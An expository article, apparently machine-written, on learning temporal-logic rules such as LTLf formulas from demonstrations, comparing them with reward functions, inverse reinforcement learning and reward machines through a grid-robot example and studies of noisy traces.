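# Learning temporal constraints from human demonstrations instead of rewards

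## What is inferred from a demonstration

Learning from demonstration gives a machine a task without written instructions. A person does the task, sensors record it, and an algorithm infers from the recording what the person meant to achieve. Many researchers represent this aim as a reward function, a numerical score that the person's behaviour comes close to maximising. Others represent it as a temporal rule, which specifies what must happen, in what order, and what must never happen. An example is "Collect the medicine before going home, and never leave it in the sun."

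Copying a person's movements is simpler than inferring a reward or constraints, but it easily fails in situations the person didn't demonstrate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city as fast as it can and learns from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies the expert's turns, it has no turn to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has instead learned that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own route. But the recording contains only the driving, so if every route passed a bakery, the recording wouldn't show whether the bakery was part of the errand.

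This problem draws on three lines of work. Software engineers mine specifications from program runs. Researchers in temporal logic inference search for formulas that separate good runs from bad ones, and *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the search when only good runs are available. Inverse reinforcement learning, from machine learning, treats the recorded behaviour as that of someone pursuing a goal.

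### Traces, predicates and specifications

A predicate is a yes-or-no fact about one step of a run, such as "the robot is on a red tile". A trace is a recorded sequence of steps, each listing which predicates were true. With the predicates red, blue, brown and yellow, a short trip across a coloured floor might give the trace

{ }, {blue}, { }, {brown}, {yellow}

in which the robot starts on a plain tile, crosses a blue one, and ends on yellow two steps after leaving another plain tile. A demonstration is a trace produced by someone doing the task as it should be done. Whatever the predicates leave out is gone from the record, so nobody can learn a rule about speed from a list of colours.

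*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as a set of acceptable traces, all of some fixed length. Each trace lists the robot's state and action at every step, and the state determines the colours. This definition makes rules easy to combine, because the traces that satisfy both of two rules are the overlap of their sets, and the traces that satisfy at least one are the union.

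This definition allows a very large number of specifications. Four predicates allow 2⁴ = 16 different steps, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different traces of ten steps. Any subset of those traces is a specification, so there are about 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion specifications. No realistic number of demonstrations would single one out. A learner needs a compact language, which temporal logic supplies, for writing down the sets that people are likely to mean. It also needs grounds for preferring some of those sets to others.

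### Four temporal operators

A temporal logic formula is a specification written with operators that refer to the order of events. LTLf is linear temporal logic on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi define its formulas recursively in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Every predicate is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), X φ and φ U ψ. The remaining symbols are abbreviations: φ ∨ ψ for "φ or ψ", φ → ψ for "if φ then ψ", F φ for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does.

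The steps of a trace are numbered from 0 to the last. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. The operators have these meanings at a step i.

| Operator | True at step i when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ, "always" | φ is true at step i and at every later step up to the last | G locked: the front door stays locked all night |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F posted: the letter goes into the postbox at some point |
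| X φ, "next" | a step i + 1 exists and φ is true there | X green: the traffic light turns green at the next step |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true at some step j, with j = i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j | heating U boiling: the stove heats the pan until the water boils |

"Until" requires the awaited event to occur, so a pan that heats forever without boiling does not satisfy the formula in the table. X φ is false at the last step for any φ because there is no next step, so G X φ is false on every finite trace. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes this strong next from a weak next, which is true at the last step.

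The operators are most useful in combination. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a service robot whose user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The paper's formula for this is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The trace {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies the formula. The trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} does not, because the robot picks up a second object before delivering the first. The one-step trace {pickup, deliver} also fails, because X requires the delivery to come at a later step than the pickup.

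### Prohibitions and obligations

A partial run can show that a robot has violated "never touch the lava", and later actions cannot undo the violation. It cannot confirm that the robot will always satisfy the constraint, because even after a thousand steps without touching lava, the robot could touch it on the next one. For "eventually recharge", a single visit to the charger satisfies the constraint permanently, but a robot that has not recharged by step 50 has not violated it, since it may still recharge later.

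Kupferman and Vardi call the beginning of a system's run a bad prefix if no continuation can satisfy the rule, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it (definitions given in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, 2026). In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), Bollig classes G p ("p always holds") as a safety property, meaning that every run that violates it has a bad prefix, and F p ("p eventually holds") as a co-safety property, meaning that every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. Bollig also proves that no later observation can reverse a verdict based on such a prefix. A monitor, a program that watches a run and reports on it, can therefore report only a violation or "undecided" for a prohibition, and only success or "undecided" for an obligation (*Towards Partial Monitoring*, 2021).

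Many rules people care about combine something that must never happen with something that must eventually happen. In the delivery formula above, a second pickup before the delivery permanently violates the rule, but if the delivery has not happened yet, it still may.

These definitions assume runs that could go on forever. When a run really ends, both kinds of rule are either satisfied or violated, because LTLf evaluates "eventually" and "always" only up to the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi show that this changes the meaning of some formulas. On an infinite run, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring, and Bollig lists it among the formulas that no finite observation can prove or disprove. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when φ holds at the last step. So anyone recording demonstrations has to know why each recording stopped. If the recorder's battery ran out halfway, the missing visit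 to the charger is no evidence against "eventually recharge", but a lava step in the same recording still counts as a violation.

A good demonstration that crosses a blue tile refutes the candidate rule "never touch blue". If a good demonstration avoids red, the learner still cannot tell whether the rule is "never touch red", because the demonstration is equally compatible with a ban on anything else that did not occur in it.

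### Rewards and the inverse problem

The mathematical description of a task starts with states, the situations the machine can be in, and actions, the things it can do in each state. The dynamics determine which state follows when the machine takes an action. If chance plays a part, they give the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Chance affects how a demonstration should be interpreted, because a demonstrator who steps into the water on a slippery floor may have done so by accident.

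A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for each state and action, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time. Usually the later ones count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Gammelli and colleagues explain that the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and that a value below 1 also keeps the discounted sum finite on endless runs, provided the rewards are bounded.

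*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot looking for a charging station on a grid. The robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, −1 for an ordinary step and −5 for bumping into a wall. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the move onto the charger carries no step penalty, a route that arrives on the fourth move is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, and one that arrives on the sixth is worth about 1.81. The robot therefore takes the shorter route, although it has no explicit rule about hurrying. The reward is also Markovian, meaning that it depends only on what happens at the current move.

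Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, and usually the dynamics as well, and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from the reward function and looks for behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), both to explain what a natural system such as an animal is optimising and to build machines that acquire a skill from an expert. Let a policy π be a way of choosing actions in each state, and let V^π(s) be the expected discounted reward from following π starting in s. The expert's policy π* must then satisfy V^π*(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s and every policy π. This condition is too easy to meet because, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good and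 so satisfies it. Ng and Russell called this difficulty degeneracy, and they addressed it by preferring rewards under which the expert beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

### A robot on a coloured grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built their paper around a small task with three rules. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid and senses the colour of the tile under it. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off.

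- The recharging rule: reach a yellow tile at some point. As a formula, F yellow.
- The lava rule: never touch a red tile. As a formula, G ¬red.
- The drying rule: after stepping on a blue tile, step on a brown tile before going to a yellow one. As a formula, G(blue → (¬yellow W brown)).

The W in the drying rule is "weak until", which *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) takes as a basic operator. Unlike U, it doesn't require the second condition to hold eventually. So ¬yellow W brown is short for (¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow, which means the robot stays off yellow until it reaches brown, or stays off yellow to the end. U would be too strict here. A robot that recharges while dry, then enters the water and stops there hasn't broken the rule, but a formula with U would reject its trace because it never reaches a brown tile.

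Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote the drying rule with operators that look backwards. In their version, whenever the robot is on yellow and has at some time been on blue, it must not have been on blue since it was last on brown. The two versions accept the same traces. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes that LTLf and its backward-looking counterpart have the same expressive power, so a rule written in one can always be rewritten in the other.

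Here is how five short traces fare, with a dash for a plain tile.

| Trace | Recharging rule | Lava rule | Drying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| –, –, yellow | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| –, blue, –, brown, yellow | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| –, blue, –, yellow | satisfied | satisfied | broken |
| –, red, yellow | satisfied | broken | satisfied |
| –, blue, – | not satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

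If the run in the bottom row were still going on, the robot could still satisfy the recharging rule. The trace in the third row has already broken the drying rule, and no later step could change that. The drying rule is logically a prohibition, even though "dry off before recharging" sounds like an obligation. It bans going from blue to yellow with no brown in between.

In the paper's scenario, the robot is already programmed with the recharging and lava rules, and a hypothetical human operator gives five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. The paper describes no recruited participants. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues scored 930 candidate formulas by how well each explained the five demonstrations, and picked the drying rule. They compared it with rewards from a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. Some of those rewards led the robot into the lava.

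Unlike the other two rules, the drying rule requires memory. The colour of the current tile is enough to determine whether a step touches lava or reaches a charger. But suppose two robots are on the same plain tile next to a charger, and only one came through the water. If both step onto the yellow tile, the drying rule allows the step for the dry robot and forbids it for the wet one. A Markovian reward over grid positions must give both steps the same value, because the position and action are the same.

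Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. An automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it, can keep track with three states: dry, wet and broken. It starts in dry. A blue tile moves it to wet, and a brown tile moves it back to dry. A yellow tile leaves it in dry but moves it from wet to broken, where it stays. It accepts every trace that ends in dry or wet. Automata can express more than LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of "the trace has an even number of steps", which an automaton can check with two states but no LTLf formula can express.

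An engineer could add "wet" to the robot's state, so that each tile has a wet and a dry version, and then write a Markovian reward that penalises recharging while wet. This requires knowing beforehand that wetness matters, which is what the operator was trying to convey. Adding the whole history to the state would remove that requirement, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the run.

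## Choosing between a reward, a constraint and a temporal formula

An engineer who wants a machine to learn from demonstrations has to decide early whether the algorithm should return a reward function, a constraint or a temporal logic formula. A constraint lists what the machine must never do while it pursues a goal the engineer has already written down. If the chosen form can't express the task, more demonstrations won't help. The choice also affects how easily the engineer can add another rule later and whether anyone can check the result by reading it.

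Learning a constraint requires inferring the least from the demonstrations, because the goal is already known. Suppose the robot on the coloured grid should reach a charger in as few moves as possible. If demonstrators keep walking around the red tiles when the straight route is shorter, their detours are evidence that red tiles are forbidden. Once this ban is a constraint, the robot must not cross a red tile, however many moves that would save. If the ban were a penalty in the reward function instead, the robot would cross a red tile whenever the moves saved outweighed the penalty.

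### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell's condition assumes an expert who always acts optimally. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes. It adds up the rewards along a trace ξ to get a total R(ξ), and gives the trace the probability

P(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here w(ξ) is the product of the probabilities that the dynamics give to each move, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all traces add up to 1. On a floor where every move succeeds, a trace with a total reward of 3 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one with a total of 1.

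In the basic version, the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features such as "red" and "yellow", and the algorithm looks for the weights. If the demonstrators visit yellow tiles more often than the current weights predict, the weight on yellow goes up. The algorithm stops when the predicted average counts match the recorded ones. Many probability distributions over traces would match them, and the exponential form is the one with the highest entropy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that it therefore favours no particular behaviour beyond what the match requires. Choosing this distribution doesn't remove the ambiguity of rewards, since different rewards can still lead to the same behaviour.

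### Learned rewards on the coloured grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared their own method with this one. They took the water and drying tiles out of the grid, which left the task of recharging without touching lava, and learned a reward from their five demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising this reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. They then removed only the charging tile at the top left. The route that maximised the reward now went through the lava, although there was a safe route to another charger.

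This can happen in a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 the first time it reaches a charger, −3 for stepping on a lava tile, and 0 for ordinary moves. A charger four moves away is worth 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 3.29. If that charger is removed, suppose the robot can reach another in ten moves by a safe route, or in six by stepping on lava at the fourth move. The safe route is worth 10 × 0.69⁹ ≈ 0.35 and the lava route is worth 10 × 0.69⁵ − 3 × 0.69³ ≈ 0.58, so the robot takes the lava route.

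A larger penalty would fix this example. The charger always comes at least one move after the lava, so a lava penalty above 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 would keep the robot out on every map. A Markovian reward can therefore express the lava rule, but a learned one may get the numbers wrong, and the robot's good behaviour on the original map doesn't reveal the error. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that a different discount factor could also fix their case. But then a person has to notice the fault and tune the number, work that learning from demonstrations should avoid.

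They next put the water back and learned a single reward for the whole task. A short-sighted agent had no incentive to move towards the chargers, and a far-sighted one went through lava to reach the charger at the bottom. So they learned two separate rewards, one for recharging while avoiding lava and one for drying off before recharging. Each reward captured its own sub-task, but combining them caused trouble:

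- Averaging the two rewards gave an agent that no longer avoided lava.
- Taking the smaller of the two at each tile gave an agent that, once wet, had no incentive to dry off or to visit a charger.
- Multiplying them almost worked, but produced faults like those of the single reward.

Two formulas combine with "and". If each formula scores an acceptable trace 1 and any other trace 0, the combined formula's score is the minimum of the two scores. Taking the minimum works here because each score applies to a whole trace, whereas it failed for rewards because they are compared tile by tile, and a low reward from one sub-task can hide a difference that matters to the other.

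This is one hand-built example with five demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared their method with only one kind of IRL and reported no success rates. Their method also had an easier task, because it had to find only the drying rule, while IRL had to learn all three rules from the same demonstrations. A lack of memory doesn't explain IRL's failures, because the learned rewards could depend on whether the robot was wet. The example shows that separately learned rewards can be hard to combine, but not how often this happens.

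### What Markovian rewards cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express. They proved this for each of three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of traces of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same expected total from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

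"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Four policies are acceptable, and no reward makes just those four the best. Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. For instance, a visitor might walk through two rooms and have to press a button in exactly one of them. Suppose pressing and not pressing earn p₁ and n₁ in the first room, and p₂ and n₂ after discounting in the second. The acceptable plans then earn p₁ + n₂ and n₁ + p₂, while the unacceptable plans earn p₁ + p₂ and n₁ + n₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The temporal formula (press ∧ X ¬press) ∨ (¬press ∧ X press) expresses the task.

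Abel and colleagues also proved that no reward can express some tasks, even if the designer can also choose either the dynamics or the discount factor. They gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters to anyone who learns a reward in one building and uses it in another.

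One experiment tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no suitable reward. It used 200 random sets for each setting of small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions, and involved no demonstrators. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these results are weak evidence about the tasks people actually want done. The theorems also cover only finite environments and deterministic policies based on the current state alone.

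*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of task that people might well want: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. "Always stay where you could get back to the start" is a modal task. LTLf can't express it directly either, because a trace records only what happened, so someone would have to supply a predicate for "could get back".

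### Reward machines and the missing memory

A defender of rewards can reply that the two-room task is easy once the state includes whether the visitor has already pressed. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to add such memory. A reward machine is an automaton that, at each step, supplies the reward function for its current memory state and then moves to its next memory state according to which predicates are true. In the paper's example, a robot delivers coffee to an office. The robot gets no reward in the first memory state, and picking up the coffee moves the machine to the second, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1. If the robot steps on a decoration and breaks it, the machine moves to a final state that gives no reward.

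A reward machine for the drying rule could use the automaton with the states dry, wet and broken, and give a positive reward for a yellow tile when the robot is dry and a negative reward for one when it is wet. This reward is Markovian over pairs of a tile and an automaton state, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it, and a grid of 100 tiles has only 300 such pairs.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine with one memory state can express any Markovian reward. With more memory states, a reward machine can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It can't count without limit, so it can't express "make as many deliveries as pickups" if the numbers are unbounded. Engineers can also translate temporal formulas into reward machines automatically. They can therefore learn a formula and still train the robot with rewards, so the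 choice between a formula and a reward is mostly about what to infer from the demonstrations.

The remaining problem is finding out which memory the task needs. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine directly from expert behaviour, and their method compared favourably with one that learns only yes-or-no rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume that the predicates are known and prove that behaviour up to a finite depth is enough to identify the machine, though not to distinguish it from equivalent ones.

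*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption about predicates. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. For example, a robot next to a charger might go straight to it after one history but turn away towards a brown tile after another. The method collects such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to search for a labelling of the states and a machine that together assign the two histories in each pair to different memory states.

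Histories of up to S × u² steps are enough for their guarantee, where S is the number of states and u is the maximum number of memory states. For 16 tiles and three memory states, that is 144 steps. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the probability of each action after every reachable history of that length. In practice, the learner would have to estimate these probabilities from recordings, and five demonstrations would be too few to do this well. An active version needs less data because it requests extensions of selected traces. Several machines can still fit the same behaviour, so Shehab and colleagues look for one with the fewest memory states. They tested the approach on simulated grids.

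### What formulas cannot express

A formula accepts or rejects a trace, so it can't rank one acceptable trace above another. "Reach the charger within 20 steps" is easy to write in LTLf, but a robot that arrives at step 19 satisfies it just as well as one that arrives at step 8. A formula also can't express how much extra battery use is worth accepting to save a minute.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the policy rankings each can produce. If neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, each policy produces one trace, which a temporal logic formula scores as 0 or 1. With only two possible scores, no formula can rank three policies in a strict order from best to worst. A Markovian reward can do this in some environments.

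Subramani and colleagues also proved that temporal logic can express some rankings of policies that Markovian rewards and reward machines can't. One example is "never touch lava" on an endless run. A policy with even a tiny fixed chance of touching lava at each step will almost surely touch it eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, while a policy with no chance of touching lava satisfies it with probability 1. Discounted rewards can't reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected total only slightly. The jump disappears on runs of fixed length, so this advantage matters less for the finite traces that people record. Subramani and colleagues found no form that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

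Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that some graded aims can become yes-or-no tasks, and they replace "run as fast as possible" with "win the race". If a rival has a 5% chance of winning at each step, a runner who needs ten steps wins with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and one who needs twelve wins with probability 0.54. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula will therefore hurry. Discounting a prize at the finish by a factor of 0.95 per step uses the same arithmetic. But the incentive to hurry comes from the rival, who is part of the dynamics, so without a rival the agent has no reason to run rather than walk.

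Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also measure how badly a run violates a formula. Their violation cost is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from the run to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps counting less. Touching lava twice therefore has a higher violation cost than touching it once. Every run that satisfies the formula has a violation cost of zero, so the measure can't rank those runs against each other.

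Formulas in signal temporal logic describe measured quantities such as distance and speed, and a trace gets a number for the margin by which it satisfies them. If the rule is to stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the robot's closest approach was 1.4 metres, the margin is 0.4. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) have a user write hard requirements, such as safety limits, and soft ones, such as efficiency. They add up the weighted margins to rank demonstrations and build a reward. A weighted sum again raises the problem of how much loss of safety a gain in efficiency can offset. They deal with this partly by giving hard requirements larger weights and partly by ending a training run as soon as the robot breaks one.

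### Who can read the result

People often prefer formulas because they expect to be able to read and correct them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, but none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret the resulting specifications.

They then ran such a test with 62 adults, some of them experts in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. Participants could answer "yes", "no, because no plan can satisfy it" or "no, because some plans lose". They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "yes" could have expected to score 50%.

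The participants tended to approve specifications, including those that allowed a loss, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formula in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues didn't test reward functions, so the study doesn't show that rewards are easier to read. Their specifications were also longer than the drying rule, with 17 to 49 symbols compared with its 11, including brackets. Still, a person reading a formula and agreeing with it isn't a sufficient check.

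### The argument for explicit norms

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL leaves out features of social norms such as their dependence on time. In the later *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), they argue that a machine should look for explicit rules even if it doesn't know whether the people it watches follow any. They present this as a "normative wager", in which the learner has to bet on whether a demonstrator is following a norm or maximising a reward, and betting wrongly on a norm does less harm. A learner that bets on a reward can't represent a norm that depends on history, while one that bets on a norm can still pick up useful regularities from a demonstrator who is maximising a reward.

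The paper connects this bet with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. Similarly, attributing a rule to a demonstrator can be useful even if the demonstrator has never thought of it.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested whether a reward learned from demonstrations can capture a temporal rule. They simulated a robot that looks after a patient who occasionally gives or withdraws consent. The robot must provide care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. In each of 500 trials, a program that followed this rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Ng and Russell's form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learned a reward from these demonstrations, and the resulting policy took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial.

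IRL failed here because it attached a reward to each state. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive at random, so under any such reward either the same action is best in every state or both actions are equally good. A Markovian reward R(s, a) that equals 1 for the correct action in each state would have made the right policy optimal. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to memory, because the state shows a signal only at the moment the patient gives it. But the state also records whether the robot gave care on the previous step, so a robot that obeys each signal and otherwise repeats its last action follows the rule with no further memory.

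The argument about memory would hold if the state left out the robot's last action, because the robot would then be unable to tell what the patient wanted on the roughly 80% of steps that have no signal. Using the last action as memory is fragile, since a robot that makes one mistake will repeat it until the next signal.

To test the second half of the wager, they ran 50 trials on a 4 × 4 grid with a random reward for each tile. The simulated demonstrator maximised the reward, and the learner inferred norms from its behaviour. In many cases a robot following the inferred norms earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They compared the robot only with the demonstrator, so the trials don't show how much better a reward learner would have done. They also didn't run norm inference on the consent task. They say it could find the rule in principle but would take a long time because the formula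 is complex. The evidence for the case in which norms should do best therefore comes from earlier results in two simple simulated domains.

They also answer two objections. The first is that a designer can simply add the patient's current preference to the state. They reply that designers of a general-purpose robot won't know beforehand which parts of the past will matter, and that storing all of it is impractical. They accept that a learner could solve the problem by working out the necessary memory as it goes. Norm inference already does this, because the automaton for a formula keeps only the history the formula needs. Newer methods for inferring reward machines do it too, so this part of the case for norms is weaker than it was in 2018.

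The other objection to norm inference is that someone has to supply the right predicates. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that IRL usually needs someone to supply features.

Arnold and Scheutz, two of the same researchers, later argued in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its purpose. Suppose a patient withdraws consent while the robot is lifting them out of bed. Under the literal rule, the robot must stop giving care at once, but the patient surely wants it to put them down safely first. A reward learned from ordinary days could fail in the same situation, but a nurse who can read an explicit rule can at least object to it beforehand.

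### Matching the form to the intent

A robot can use several forms together, for example a constraint against lava, a formula for drying off and a reward for speed.

| What the person wants | Example | Suitable form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of many acceptable behaviours | Arrive as soon as possible | Reward | The learned numbers may give the wrong behaviour on a new map |
| A compromise between aims | Save time, but not at any cost in battery | Reward, or weighted signal temporal logic | Someone has to set the exchange rate or infer it |
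| A known goal with unknown limits | Reach the charger quickly, but some tiles are off limits | Constraint alongside the known reward | The result depends on having the right goal |
| A ban on a single event | Never touch red | Constraint, or G ¬red | As a reward, the penalty must be large enough for every map |
| A required order, or a rule that depends on the past | Dry off before recharging | Formula, or reward machine | The learner has to find the right memory |
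| A new rule added to old ones | Keep avoiding lava, and now dry off too | Formulas joined by "and" | The rules may conflict, leaving no acceptable trace |
| Counting without a limit | Make as many deliveries as pickups | None of these without extra memory | Automata have finitely many memory states |
| Keeping an option open | Always be able to get back | Formula with a special predicate | Someone has to work out when the predicate is true |

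## Recording runs and searching for a formula that fits

An engineer who wants to learn a temporal formula has to choose the predicates before recording anything. If the robot on the coloured grid logs red, yellow and brown tiles but not blue ones, no number of demonstrations will yield the drying rule.

Predicates about measured quantities also need a threshold. "Near the charger" might mean within 10 centimetres or within a metre. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns such thresholds together with the automaton. It begins with transitions that accept every reading and splits them only when the labelled runs would otherwise lead to a contradiction. The engineer no longer has to guess the threshold, but still has to record the distance.

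Every extra predicate makes the search longer and adds rules that fit by accident, so recording everything isn't a solution. For example, if the kitchen radio happened to be on during all five demonstrations of a recipe, the rule "keep the radio on" would fit them perfectly.

### Misread, missing and unfinished steps

Suppose a detector reads each predicate correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. A run of 20 steps with four predicates has 80 readings, so the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45, and more than half of such runs will contain at least one mistake.

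One missed tile can make a search reject the correct rule. If the robot crosses water, dries off and recharges, but the detector misses the brown tile, the recorded trace is {blue}, { }, {yellow}. This trace breaks the drying rule even though the demonstration was good, so a search that requires a formula to fit every run will reject the rule. Maximum entropy IRL is less sensitive to such errors because it matches average counts, and one missed tile in a hundred steps hardly changes an average.

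If the recorder drops the entire brown step, the trace becomes {blue}, {yellow}, with the same consequence. Lost steps also affect any formula that uses X, because "next" then refers to a different moment.

If a recording stopped before the robot reached the charger, the engineer should mark the run as unfinished. The learner will then discard a formula only if no continuation of the run could satisfy it.

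One way to handle errors is to let the formula misclassify some runs. Gaglione and colleagues look for a small formula that gets at least a chosen share of the labels right. They generated 148 sets of simulated runs from 12 known formulas and flipped the labels of 5% of the runs. When allowed to misclassify up to 10% of the runs, their search usually found a formula, even where an exact search reached its 15-minute limit. But this approach counts a whole run as an error because of one bad reading, and with five demonstrations, 10% is less than one run.

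Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, try to correct the readings instead. They measure the difference between two traces by the Hamming distance, which is the number of individual readings that someone would have to change to turn one into the other. Around each recorded trace they generate every variant within a chosen distance. For the trace {a}, {b} and a distance of 1, the group has five members:

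- {a}, {b}
- { }, {b}
- {a, b}, {b}
- {a}, {a, b}
- {a}, { }

The search then looks for the smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one variant in each group, again allowing some groups to fail. The groups grow quickly with distance. A run with 80 readings has 81 variants within distance 1 and 3,241 within distance 2. The distance is defined only for traces of equal length, so the method doesn't cover dropped steps.

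Fahim and colleagues tested this on simulated runs. They generated runs that a known formula accepts or rejects, then altered the readings of one predicate at a few steps. They compared their method with the search that tolerates wrong labels, and with a version of that search that lets the user require certain predicates in the formula. The unmodified search did worst. Here are the results of the other two methods on six common kinds of rule, with p and q as the predicates.

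| True rule | Fahim and colleagues | Modified earlier search |
|---|---|---|
| G(p → G q) | G(p → q) | p → G q |
| F p → (¬q U p) | ¬q U p | (q → p) U p |
| G ¬q | ¬q | ¬q |
| G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ F p) | (p → q) U q | p → X q |
| F q | q | q |
| F p → (q U p) | q U p | q U p |

Neither method recovered any of the six rules. The rule "never q" was learned as "not q at the first step", which permits q at every later step. Fahim and colleagues conclude that their formulas tend to be closer to the truth, but they judged this by reading the formulas and leave a numerical measure to future work. In four of the six cases, the two methods' formulas are logically equivalent. One such pair is ¬q U p and (q → p) U p, which are equivalent because before the first p, "if q then p" can hold only if q is false.

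They also tested their method on four cases with a heating and cooling system. The true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. In three cases the method returned "whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the implication, so a system that never cools anything satisfies it. The fourth case took 73 seconds and produced a longer formula that was also wrong.

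Part of the difficulty lies in the approach itself. If a formula has to fit only one variant of each run, more formulas fit, so the smallest one stays the same size or gets smaller. Protecting against misread steps therefore requires more runs or prior knowledge about the rule.

### Mining rules from programs

Software engineers faced these problems first, because a computer can easily record its own runs. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) traces the automatic generation of program properties back to the 1970s. Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced the term "specification mining" in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They wanted to find the rules that programs must follow when they use a software library.

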